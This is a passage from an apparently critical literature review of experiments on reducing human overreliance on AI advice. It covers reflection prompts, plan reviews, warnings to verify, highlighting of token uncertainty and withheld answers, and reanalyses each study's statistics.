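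The gaps may still have made people think harder, but if so, the extra thinking did not make up for the missing information. To isolate the effect of thinking, researchers would need to give everyone the same information and vary only how much work people must do with it. Danry and colleagues came closer to this, because a question can contain most of what is in the explanation it replaces. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Letting people draw the last conclusion themselves may help, but hiding the information they need to draw it seems to do harm.

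The success of full explanations is consistent with the nutrition experiment, where people who saw explanations followed a lot of wrong advice. That experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it could not show whether explanations reduced or increased overreliance.

Complete explanations don't always help either. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a maze experiment in which written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance, perhaps because following them took so much effort.

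*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* suggests that partial explanations could be valuable in fields such as medical diagnosis. Its results support using partial explanations rather than none, but give no reason to replace full explanations with partial ones. Diagnoses are also much harder to check than sums or spellings. A fall in overreliance does not show whether partial explanations made people doubt correct suggestions too.

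People high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more from the explanations. *To Trust or to Think* reached a similar conclusion about forcing functions. Explanations, too, may therefore help people who dislike effortful thinking the least.

### A checkpoint beside every sentence

Thinking-box, a tool described by the South Korean university KAIST (2026), is designed for longer answers, where users don't know which sentence to doubt. It adds reflection prompts to individual sentences in a chatbot's answer to a search question. The researchers based the prompts on a list of common patterns in hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The prompts encourage people to check the answer line by line but don't reveal whether a sentence is true.

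KAIST contrasts Thinking-box with having a second language model judge the answer and give the user a verdict. Verdicts are quicker to use, but the second model can also be wrong, and people may stop examining anything it has not flagged. Thinking-box avoids this by treating all sentences the same way. As a result, users spend as much attention on sound sentences as on false ones, and they have to catch errors by using their own knowledge or looking things up.

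Sixteen people each tried every version in a within-subjects study. They were significantly better at filtering out distorted claims with the sentence-level prompts, but the prompts took more time and mental effort than automated verdicts. KAIST's summary does not include the size of the improvement.

With 16 participants, even an exact figure would be an imprecise estimate of the true improvement. If the improvement varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an ordinary paired test. A measured improvement of 12 points would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 23 points, so the true benefit might be negligible or very large. And if the true improvement was 5 points, the study could have reached significance only by overestimating it more than twofold.

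A significant result from a study this small is a good reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence for choosing Thinking-box over a tool that gives verdicts, particularly when the prompts take users more time. If scores varied as much between people as they did in this study, a new study would need about 130 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement. KAIST also says the tool fosters long-term habits of checking information, but showing that would require testing people again weeks later, without the prompts.

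## Reflection prompts in writing, planning and search

Many AI tools now show users a plan before starting a long piece of work. The plan is much shorter than the finished draft, so a user could catch a bad approach there without checking every sentence. But people can accept a plausible plan as carelessly as a plausible answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether reflection prompts about the plan help people notice its flaws.

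### Five drafts, three with a flawed plan

The researchers recruited 214 people through Prolific to each review an AI's work on five writing tasks. Participants read the instructions and the source material, then clicked a button to see the AI's plan and draft. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had written both in advance, so everyone saw the same text. Participants then rated how ready the work was to use, answered a prompt if their group had one, rated the work again and wrote feedback on what should change.

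Three of the plans had a seeded error, and each draft followed its plan:

- For a report on user reviews of a productivity app, one step told the AI to emphasize the positives, although many reviewers complained of failed syncing and vanishing reminders.
- For a summary of a city council meeting, the plan had no step for follow-up actions, which the instructions had asked for.
- For a short summary of new research on when Anne Frank died, the plan added unneeded steps, including one on the symbolic importance of her diary.

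The other two tasks, a library notice and an essay in favor of importing prescription drugs, had no seeded error.

Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as accurate if it identified the error seeded in a flawed draft or raised no false alarm about a sound one. Participants did not have to use the drafts for anything. The overreliance rate is the share of flawed drafts on which they missed the error, so it measures error detection.

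The scoring rule could miss some real errors that participants caught. GPT-4o's summary of the council meeting also describes the vote as unanimous, but the minutes show only that the motion carried. A participant who objected to this but overlooked the missing follow-up actions would still have been counted as overreliant.

### The two prompts

In the product-review task, the flawed step was "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements." The assumptions prompt asked participants what assumptions lay behind a step they chose, and they had to examine at least one of the six steps. For the flawed step, it offered two possible answers and a box for another. One answer was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence, which matters most. The other was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive.

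For the what-if prompt, participants picked the most critical step in the plan and answered the question "What happens if this step fails or changes?" in a few words.

A third group answered both prompts, starting with the one about assumptions. The control group clicked a "Proceed" button instead, but still had to rate each draft twice and say what was wrong with it, and good feedback could earn a bonus. Asking for this feedback is already a kind of reflection prompt, so the experiment may understate how much a prompt would add in everyday software.

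### Did naming assumptions reduce overreliance?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most. People who answered it missed the fewest seeded errors, while those who answered the what-if prompt missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (χ² = 10.25, corrected p = 0.008). The effect size (Cramér's V) was 0.19, which for groups of these sizes means a gap of at most 19 percentage points.

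No other difference in overreliance was significant. In particular, none of the prompts did significantly better than having no prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them reduces overreliance. The gap between the two prompts could mean that naming assumptions helped, that the what-if question did harm, or both. The control group's overall accuracy fell between that of the two prompt groups.

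The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Only 45 people completed the tasks with the assumptions prompt and 60 with no prompt, so a 10-point improvement in error detection would probably not have been statistically significant.

The unequal group sizes are also a slight worry. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, so the groups should have started almost equal, and about a quarter of the assumptions group must have left before the end. If the less careful people left, the prompt would look more effective than it was. However, 59 people finished in the group with both prompts, so the assumptions prompt probably did not cause people to leave.

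The significant result may also be weaker than it looks. The test treats a person's answers on the three flawed drafts as independent, but someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss another. If those answers were correlated at 0.3, a rough adjustment would raise the corrected p-value from 0.008 to about 0.07.

A statistical model in the paper's Appendix C allows for repeated answers from the same person, as well as for differences between tasks and participants. It should have settled the matter, but it ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order:

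| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy in the model | Odds of accurate feedback, relative to no prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 0.45 |
| Both prompts | 2nd | 42% | 0.67 |
| No prompt | 3rd | 52% | – |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 1.24 |

Taken literally, the model implies that naming assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half (p = 0.002), but the paper describes the model's results as consistent with the raw results.

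One possible explanation is that the researchers accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback when they fitted the model. In the raw data, people did worse on drafts with errors, but in the model they did better on them, so the order of the tasks is also reversed. The model also implies that open-minded thinkers gave less accurate feedback, which would be surprising, and the appendix at one point interprets the assumptions group's low score as a sign of fewer mistakes. If the codes were swapped, the assumptions prompt roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt, which would be much better evidence for the headline claim than the main text offers.

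But reversed coding would not explain everything. In the model, the assumptions and what-if groups are 25 points apart, while the effect size for the same comparison in the raw data (V = 0.12) allows a gap of only about 12. The appendix also gives two very different p-values for the assumptions prompt against no prompt, 0.002 and 0.33. The data would have to be reanalysed to find out which figures are right. Until then, the experiment gives some evidence that the assumptions prompt works better than the what-if prompt, but doesn't establish whether it works better than no prompt.

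### Better thinking or better hints?

Ghosh and colleagues explain the difference between the prompts by the kind of thinking each was meant to produce. They took both kinds from a list of critical thinking skills by the psychologist Diane Halpern. Naming assumptions is a form of argument analysis, which means examining the premises behind a conclusion. The what-if question calls for hypothesis testing, which here means imagining a change and working out its consequences. They suggest that hypothesis testing takes more effort and is less suited to a quick review.

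Participants' own accounts don't support the idea that each prompt produced the intended kind of thinking. The researchers classified written comments about how the prompts had affected people's thinking. Signs of hypothesis testing were most common in the assumptions group, and signs of argument analysis were most common in the what-if group, though the difference was not significant.

A simpler explanation is that the assumptions prompt contained better hints. In the product-review task, it brought up a balanced view, which the flawed plan lacked. In the council task, one of the suggested assumptions was that executives don't need to focus on action items, so a participant who opened that question was practically told what was missing. The what-if prompt used the same wording for every task and gave no such clues.

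The what-if question also directed attention away from the errors by asking about the most critical step. In the council plan, nobody could pick the missing step because it wasn't on the list. In the Anne Frank task, the error was the inclusion of unnecessary steps, which someone looking for the most critical step has little reason to choose. A what-if question about which step the plan could do without, or what it had left out, might have worked better.

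Researchers could separate the effect of thinking from the effect of hints by removing the suggested answers from the assumptions prompt and leaving only the text box. This would also avoid mistakes in the suggestions, which GPT-4o had helped to write. One suggestion for the product-review task mentions a 300-word limit that the instructions never set. The draft was 521 words long, so a participant who believed the prompt could have wrongly criticized it for exceeding the limit.

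Interviews with 12 other people suggest that the prompts might also help by getting people to check the source material. Seven of the 12 looked at it only after they had seen the AI's plan and draft, and people often went back to it in response to both prompts. One participant had skimmed the product-review draft without knowing how to begin checking it. After seeing the assumptions prompt, this person returned to a particular step where the AI seemed to have relied on information that wasn't in the source. If the prompts work this way, telling people to compare the plan with the source might work as well as either prompt.

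### Feeling helped and being helped

According to the paper's abstract, participants found the what-if prompt more helpful, even though it did worse. The evidence for that preference is weak. The two prompts' helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly, and in the interviews six people liked the assumptions prompt best and four preferred the what-if prompt.

People rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, but the combination did not significantly improve accuracy over no prompt, and raw accuracy was lower than with the assumptions prompt alone. People also found the combined questions more mentally demanding than the assumptions questions. The researchers suggest that several prompts may divide people's attention. People may also assume that they have checked more thoroughly because answering more questions took more effort.

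Counting changes of mind can mislead in the same way. People who named assumptions were more likely than the control group to change their rating of how ready the draft was (corrected p = 0.03), although the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for individual differences. The measure includes changes in either direction, so a participant who raised their rating of a flawed draft would count as much as one who spotted the flaw.

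In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested provocations, which are short critiques placed beside an AI's suggestions. They asked 24 spreadsheet users to shortlist either charities for grants or bad movies for a family movie night. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half the participants also saw a provocation with each criterion. One provocation, for example, was that a criterion might exclude grants that benefit children indirectly.

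Participants said the provocations helped them think critically, and some of their comments support this. One person considered only after reading a provocation that new charities have had little time to build a record. But each participant saw only one version of the tool, so they could not know how critically they would have thought without the provocations.

Questionnaire scores showed no overall increase in reflection. On one questionnaire, the median score was 3.31 out of 5 with provocations and 3.59 without, and on another it was 3.68 with and 3.79 without. Neither difference was significant. People who saw provocations agreed less strongly that they had considered that the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.08 against 4.08, p = 0.039). They also agreed more strongly that the system "provides security". Perhaps they assumed that an AI that criticised its own suggestions had already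 checked them.

That reading is speculative, because only three of the 30 questions across the two questionnaires showed significant differences, and one or two would be expected by chance. But all three pointed toward less scrutiny with provocations, so designers have reason to test whether a visible warning makes people feel safer than they should.

The study could not measure error detection, because the researchers told participants that there was no correct shortlist. They compared how similar the shortlists were, since AI tools may make different people's work more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity for the charity shortlists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without. For the movie shortlists, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without. These differences were not significant either. Even if they were real, a more unusual shortlist could reflect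 independent judgment or a poor choice.

### More searching, and more confidence

Studies of AI search have mostly measured how actively people search. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and colleagues (2025) gave 40 university students up to 25 minutes to research how AI is affecting education. The students used Perplexity, a search tool that writes an answer and links to its sources. Half also received metacognitive prompts, which direct people's attention to their own thinking. A researcher watched over Zoom and sent these at suitable moments. For example, the researcher asked whether the student had found anything unexpected in an answer, or "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?"

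| What the researchers measured | With prompts | Without prompts | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics covered (average) | 4.90 | 2.60 | 0.006 |
| Students who followed up an idea with further questions | 80% | 50% | 0.047 |
| Queries (average) | 6.20 | 4.25 | 0.053 |
| Sources opened (average) | 3.75 | 2.75 | 0.144 |

The increase in topics is the most convincing result, though the prompts nearly asked students to cover more topics. For example, a student who read about the benefits of AI in schools and then asked about the drawbacks when prompted had covered another topic. The result for follow-up questions is less certain, because an exact test, which suits such a small sample better, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

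The prompts may also have kept some students from finishing too early. Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 with prompts. Some of those who stopped early had asked only one question and thought the first answer was enough, so they had little chance of noticing an error that a second answer or a source might have revealed.

But asking more questions is a poor way to catch errors if all the answers come from the same AI. Suppose one answer in ten contains a false claim and users notice a fifth of those claims. Someone who asks 6.2 questions instead of 4.25 will then believe 46% more false claims, on average. The extra questions improve error detection only if they expose contradictions or lead people to check the sources. In this study, the increase in sources opened was not significant, and the study did not measure whether Perplexity's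 answers contained errors or whether students noticed them.

The prompts may work better against one-sided answers than against false facts, because people can often notice a missing side of an argument just by thinking. After the question about missing perspectives, one student realised that Perplexity had presented only positive effects, and asked for negative ones. The flawed report on product reviews was also one-sided.

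The prompts in this experiment depended on a human observer. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) automated the prompts in a search tool with a chat window and a notepad, and compared it with the same tool without prompts. Each of the 146 participants researched one of two questions: whether to ban social media for people under 16, or whether to let students listen to music during exams. They then gave their opinion and rated their confidence in it.

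On the music question, people who received the prompts entered a wider range of queries (p = 0.045). The researchers measured this by turning each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how far each person's queries were from that person's average query. The range did not differ significantly on the social media question, which participants knew more about. The average number of sources opened barely changed on either topic, from 2.49 to 2.78 for music and from 2.61 to 2.76 for social media.

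People who received the prompts were nevertheless more confident in their opinions (p = 0.035). Singh and colleagues suggest this may reflect deeper engagement with the sources, but the search records provide little evidence of this. The tool also praised people for good habits, which might raise their confidence whether or not they had learned anything. For example, someone who had opened at least one source could get a message that began "Great job engaging with the sources!"

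Higher confidence is an improvement only if people's judgments also improve. Otherwise it makes calibration worse, and a confident person may be less inclined to check further. The two questions in this study were matters of opinion, so the answers could not show whether people's judgments had improved. The researchers also tested what participants had learned, but have left the results for later work. They say they don't yet know whether the added confidence is well calibrated.

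### When people keep the error and the correction

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) measured errors more directly, by examining what people wrote with an AI's help. In the study, 34 employees of a large company answered eight questions about topics such as vacation and health insurance. They saw the relevant company document and a reply from an AI, which they could edit or replace. Four of the AI's replies were hallucinations, meaning here that they sounded relevant but had no basis in the document.

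The researchers adapted cognitive forcing functions, which had reduced overreliance in the 2021 nutrition experiment. One group had to write a reply before seeing the AI's, and another had to read the document first. A third saw the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's reply highlighted in color, which is closer to fact-checking. Each person used the assigned feature on half the questions.

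On a six-point checklist of accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document, replies averaged 5.77 when the AI's text was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. None of the features significantly reduced this drop. Some of the drop may have come from the questions themselves, because the hallucinations always appeared on the same four questions. On one of these, about the length of maternity leave, the right answer was to say you didn't know and refer the employee to a manager.

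There was also little overreliance for the features to prevent. Human raters judged that people had used the AI's text in 92% of replies when it was sound and in only 13% when it was a hallucination. The 92% may be too high, since a correct reply that someone wrote alone could resemble the AI's. The 13% amounts to about 18 replies across three groups, with and without the features, which is far too few to show whether any of the features worked. People probably did well because they had the document in front of them and were told to check the AI against it.

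Writing a reply before seeing the AI's did not always stop people from adopting its errors. One participant wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's reply and replaced their answer with its unsupported claim about losing benefits.

Others kept both the AI's error and the correct information. One question was whether an employee could use the company credit card to book a hotel for personal travel, and the AI wrongly answered yes. One participant copied that answer and then added the correct rule from the document, which says to use a personal card, so the message would have given the employee contradictory instructions.

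This mistake does not fit the usual division between following and rejecting advice. The participant had found the right information in the source but had not recognised that it contradicted the AI. Ashktorab and colleagues see such replies as a possible drawback of forcing functions, but do not report whether the replies were more common when people used one. Someone who has already written an answer may find it easier to add the AI's text than to choose between the two. A prompt for this kind of task might work better if it asked whether the two versions can both be true.

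## A reminder to verify, highlighted uncertainty and a withheld answer

Many chatbots warn in small print that the AI can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues tested whether this kind of warning changes how people use the AI's advice. They compared it with two more elaborate designs, one that highlighted the words with the lowest probability and one that left out the answer itself.

### Two logic questions and two jars

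Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant answered two logic questions and two estimation questions, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. By design, about half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

The logic questions came from a law-school admission test and had five options each. In one, cyclists who always wear helmets have fewer collisions than those who wear them only on the road, yet making helmets compulsory everywhere does not reduce collisions. Participants had to pick the fact that would explain this. The correct answer was that only very careful riders wear a helmet when the law does not require one. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right before seeing any advice, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

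For the estimation questions, participants guessed from photos how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). The AI's advice ranged from much too low to much too high.

One group saw plain advice with an explanation. The others saw one of these versions:

- **Reminder.** Every piece of advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
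- **Highlighting.** A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. Tokens with a probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those below about 61% in pink. Participants knew that the colors meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it.
- **Withheld answer.** On the logic questions, the AI argued for an option without stating it. On the jar questions, it estimated the volume of the jar and of one chickpea, and left the division to the participant.

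### Results on the logic questions

| | Followed helpful advice (RLR) | Resisted unhelpful advice (RSR) | Appropriate reliance ratio | Sensitivity d′ | Response bias c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Withheld answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.53 | +0.06 |

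Bo and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c. The last two columns come from putting their rounded rates into the formulas given earlier.

With plain advice, people followed 56% of the unhelpful suggestions. Highlighting uncertainty and withholding the answer both reduced this significantly, to 38% and 37%. People in these groups also followed less of the helpful advice, by 14 and 8 percentage points, though neither drop was significant (p = 0.1 and 0.2). The change in c suggests that much of the effect, particularly with highlighting, came from a general reluctance to follow the AI.

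The reminder to verify was the only design that significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio (p = 0.04). People who saw it resisted more of the unhelpful advice and followed slightly more of the helpful advice. Their sensitivity (d′) was more than twice as high as with plain advice.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Neither rate rose significantly by itself, and the ratio for the reminder was one of three that the researchers compared with plain advice on this task. A standard correction for three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.12. The published p-values also seem to be one-sided, which makes them about half as large as the usual two-sided values. In the jar results, for instance, two groups with the same RLR of 0.8 have a p-value of 0.5, whereas a two-sided test would give a value near 1.

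The gain in d′ is just as uncertain. Each group had about 60 disagreements in which the advice was helpful and 110 in which it was not, so a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 1.0. The disagreements all came from two questions, and a reminder might work differently on others.

### How often must the AI be wrong for caution to pay?

Whether highlighting or withholding the answer is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong when it disagrees with people. Call that share w. For every disagreement, the change in the number of good decisions is:

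w × (rise in RSR) − (1 − w) × (fall in RLR)

Withholding the answer raised RSR by 0.19 and lowered RLR by 0.08, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is wrong in about 30% of disagreements (0.08 / 0.27). Highlighting raised RSR by 0.18 and lowered RLR by 0.14, so its break-even point is about 44% (0.14 / 0.32). Below the break-even point for each design, people make better decisions with plain advice. The reminder has no break-even point because it improved both rates.

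In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was wrong in about 38% of its disagreements with people. At that rate, withholding the AI's answer would have helped a little, and highlighting uncertainty would have done slightly more harm than good.

How accurate the AI can be before these designs stop helping also depends on how good people are at the task. Suppose they get 36% of questions right alone, as in this experiment, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Withholding the answer helps only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time, and highlighting only if it is right less than about 63% of the time. For people who get 80% right alone, withholding helps until the AI is right about 92% of the time. Their own answers match most of the AI's right answers, so a disagreement is more likely to mean that the AI has made a mistake. This assumes that more skilled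 people would respond to the designs as the participants did, which nobody has tested.

All of these figures depend on drops in RLR that may have been due to chance. If withholding the answer did not really reduce the use of helpful advice, withholding it would improve decisions overall at any error rate. If the true drop were 16 points instead of 8, the break-even error rate would rise from 30% to 46%.

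These break-even points also apply only if both mistakes do equal harm. If following bad advice did three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, they would fall to about 12% for the withheld answer and 21% for highlighting. A design might therefore be worth using in a hospital even if it would be a nuisance in a quiz app.

However, a good reliance decision doesn't always produce a right answer, because RSR here also counts cases in which people kept their own wrong answer instead of switching to the AI's wrong answer. People's own answer was probably right in only about 40% of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. If the designs worked as well in those cases as in the others, the break-even points for right final answers would be about 51% for the withheld answer and 66% for highlighting.

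This helps explain why none of the designs significantly raised final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 46% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, up from 36% before. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. With about 200 answers in each group, the experiment could detect only accuracy differences of about 10 points or more, and the reliance results suggest that any real difference would be smaller.

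### The jars of beans

On the jar questions, people could follow the AI partway. The researchers measured this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and changes to 400 has a weight of 0.5. Advice counted as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the person's first guess.

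The researchers analysed the results with three cutoffs for reliance: any movement toward the advice, movement of more than half the distance, and nearly complete adoption. None of the designs significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio at any cutoff.

Withholding the answer worked particularly badly. At the middle cutoff, people's RLR fell from 0.80 with plain advice to 0.45, while their RSR rose only from 0.39 to 0.55. They therefore followed 45% of both the helpful and the unhelpful advice, for a d′ of zero, compared with about 0.56 for plain advice. By the same calculation as before, this trade would help overall only if more than about 69% of the advice were unhelpful. Bo and colleagues suggest that people did not think the answer was worth the arithmetic. To recover one of the AI's estimates, for example, they had to divide 461 by 0.52.

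With the reminder, people were significantly less likely to fully adopt unhelpful estimates, but they also fully adopted somewhat fewer helpful ones. With highlighting, full adoption of helpful estimates fell significantly, from 47% to 30%. Average error was about the same after the advice (47.0%) as before it (45.7%), and no design made a significant difference.

The reminder may have failed here partly because people had little to check. Most of the beans were hidden inside the jar, and the researchers had asked people not to use outside help. With a logic question, by contrast, people could reread the question and compare the AI's argument with the other options.

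### Confidence and time

Across all four groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after wrong reliance decisions than after right ones (p = 0.02). Within individual groups, this pattern was significant only for highlighting, which is meant to tell people when to be unsure.

The reminder showed some promise. On the logic questions, among people who saw it and switched to the AI's answer, confidence rose significantly less when switching was a mistake. No other group showed this difference on those questions. The reminder did not produce it on the jar questions, where the withheld answer was the only design in which confidence rose more after right decisions than after wrong ones overall. Bo and colleagues made many such comparisons, so a few could easily be significant by chance.

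People spent about as long on advice with a reminder as on plain advice, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone. They took significantly longer with highlighting, and longest with the withheld answer, which nearly doubled the relative time on the jar questions. The reminder was the quickest of the three designs and had the best results, so extra time did not reliably lead to better decisions. People rated the advice as less helpful with all three designs, and highlighting also made them think it was less accurate.

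### Why do some warnings fail?

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which medical students ignored a warning much like the reminder. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year students three cases that each plausibly fit two diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

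Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The confidence interval ran from roughly half the odds of changing to more than twice the odds, so a sizable effect is still possible. Even without the warning, students rejected about 85% of the advice, so there was little overreliance to prevent. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the AI's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further.

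The trial also could not show whether the warning helped students detect errors, because the cases were deliberately ambiguous and neither keeping nor changing a diagnosis was clearly wrong. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those who had seen the warning were somewhat more likely to explain why they disagreed with the AI (60% against 51%, p = 0.059). The warning may have prompted a little more thought without changing any decisions.

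*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task with clear right answers. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which color was more common. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on ten of them, always for the same mixture of colors, such as 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

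These warnings, unlike the reminder or the warning to medical students, appeared only once, before the task began. In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

| Errors on the mixture that the AI got wrong | With the AI | Later, without the AI |
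| --- | --- | --- |
| **Experiment 1** (175 people) | | |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** (198 people) | | |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 3** (243 people) | | |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who received a warning made fewer errors in every comparison, but the statistical support varies. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. By then, that group had begun to follow the AI's mistakes more often, while the warned group had stayed cautious. The paper concludes that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

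The second experiment gives the clearest evidence that a warning helps, with a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.005). The third used the same warning and found no significant difference, either with the AI or afterwards. Vicente and Matute still credit the warning with reducing the uptake of bias, because after the AI was gone, warned participants did not differ significantly from people who had never had it, whereas unwarned participants did. But the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not significant.

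The warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups made very few errors on the other mixtures, where the AI was right. That was probably because the task was easy. In the third experiment, people who never had the AI got 96% of the critical images right, so anyone who looked carefully could usually see when the AI was wrong. On a hard logic question, a warning is more likely to make people reject correct advice too.

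The amount of overreliance may explain the differences between these trials better than the wording or specificity of the warnings. With plain advice, people in the logic experiment followed 56% of unhelpful suggestions, while the medical students rarely followed the AI at all. The students had probably also seen a similar notice in ChatGPT many times. The wording was similar in the reminder that seemed to work and the warning that the medical students ignored, since both told people to check, and both came with the advice. Specificity also seemed to matter little, since a general warning in the second experiment reduced errors about as much as an exact error rate had in the first.

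But the same warning had much less effect in Vicente and Matute's third experiment than in their second, even though overreliance was at least as common. Some of the variation is therefore probably due to chance. It is also unclear how long any benefit would last. Bo and colleagues showed their reminder four times at most, and they warn that people who see it every day may learn to ignore it.

### Do highlights mark the right words?

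A warning on every answer doesn't show people which answer to doubt. Highlighting uncertainty is meant to do that, and it worked much better when Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested it on AI search in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* than it did in the logic experiment.

The participants imagined running a delivery business and had to choose whichever of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI users took about half as long, and both groups did well on most comparisons. On the last comparison, the AI tended to give a vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, and 47% of the AI users chose the right vehicle, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

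In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool to make three comparisons. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the last comparison, where the AI's first answer was usually wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose the right vehicle. Red highlights raised this to 53%, and red and green together to 58%. Both gains were significant, and accuracy on the two easier comparisons stayed high in all groups.

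The improvement came mostly from people who searched again. Among those who had asked the AI for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 people with highlights asked a useful follow-up question on the last task, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the previous task, where the AI's answer was right, 5 of 24 people with highlights had followed up, so they checked more often when the answer was wrong.

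The conditions were very favorable to highlighting, though. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the last task, so red highlights appeared mainly where there was a mistake, and a second search would usually correct it. The experiment shows that many people will check when a highlight is reliable and checking is easy, but over 40% of people still chose the wrong vehicle. It does not show that ordinary token probabilities are reliable enough to produce such highlights.

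The type of content may also matter. A low probability for a measurement may well mean that other measurements were plausible, whereas a low probability for a word in an argument may only mean that a synonym would have fitted. Bo and colleagues highlighted words of every kind, and their participants could not ask the AI follow-up questions. The researchers also manipulated the AI's recommendations to produce wrong advice, which may have weakened any link between a token's probability and whether the answer was right.

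Programmers face a similar problem when an AI writes code. A model naming a new variable has many good options, so any one of them gets a low probability even if nothing is wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, therefore compared highlighting based on the model's probabilities with highlighting based on edit probability, the chance that a programmer would have to change or delete a token.

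To estimate edit probability, the researchers had six programmers correct the AI's code for each of three short tasks, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Thirty other programmers each did one task with these highlights, one with highlights on tokens that the AI had been unlikely to generate, and one with no highlights. The two kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text overall.

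| | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-probability highlights than with generation-probability highlights, and found them more useful. The difference in tests passed was not significant. Generation-probability highlights had no measurable benefit over no highlights.

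On one task, the AI used the wrong function name and a keyword that does not exist in Python. The generation-probability highlights missed both errors and marked some correct code instead. Programmers seem to have learned to ignore these highlights. They changed 26% of the tokens marked by them, and 23% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. They changed 65% of the tokens with high edit probability when those tokens were highlighted, and 47% when nothing was.

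The highlights in this test were about as good as anyone could make them, because they drew on corrections other people had already made to the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had fixed yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it could learn from records of how programmers edit AI suggestions. Tools for ordinary prose would need a comparable record of corrections, perhaps from settings like the consulting firm Accenture, where a trial tested highlighting in business writing.

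Accurate highlights can also draw attention away from other mistakes. On one coding task, deleting a highlighted zero made the program pass all the tests the researchers supplied, but it still failed in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with edit-probability highlights submitted code with this flaw, as did three of ten with generation-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit-probability highlights submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other two groups. Only eight people made the mistake, so the difference in speed may be due to chance, but it would be consistent with programmers treating unmarked code as safe.

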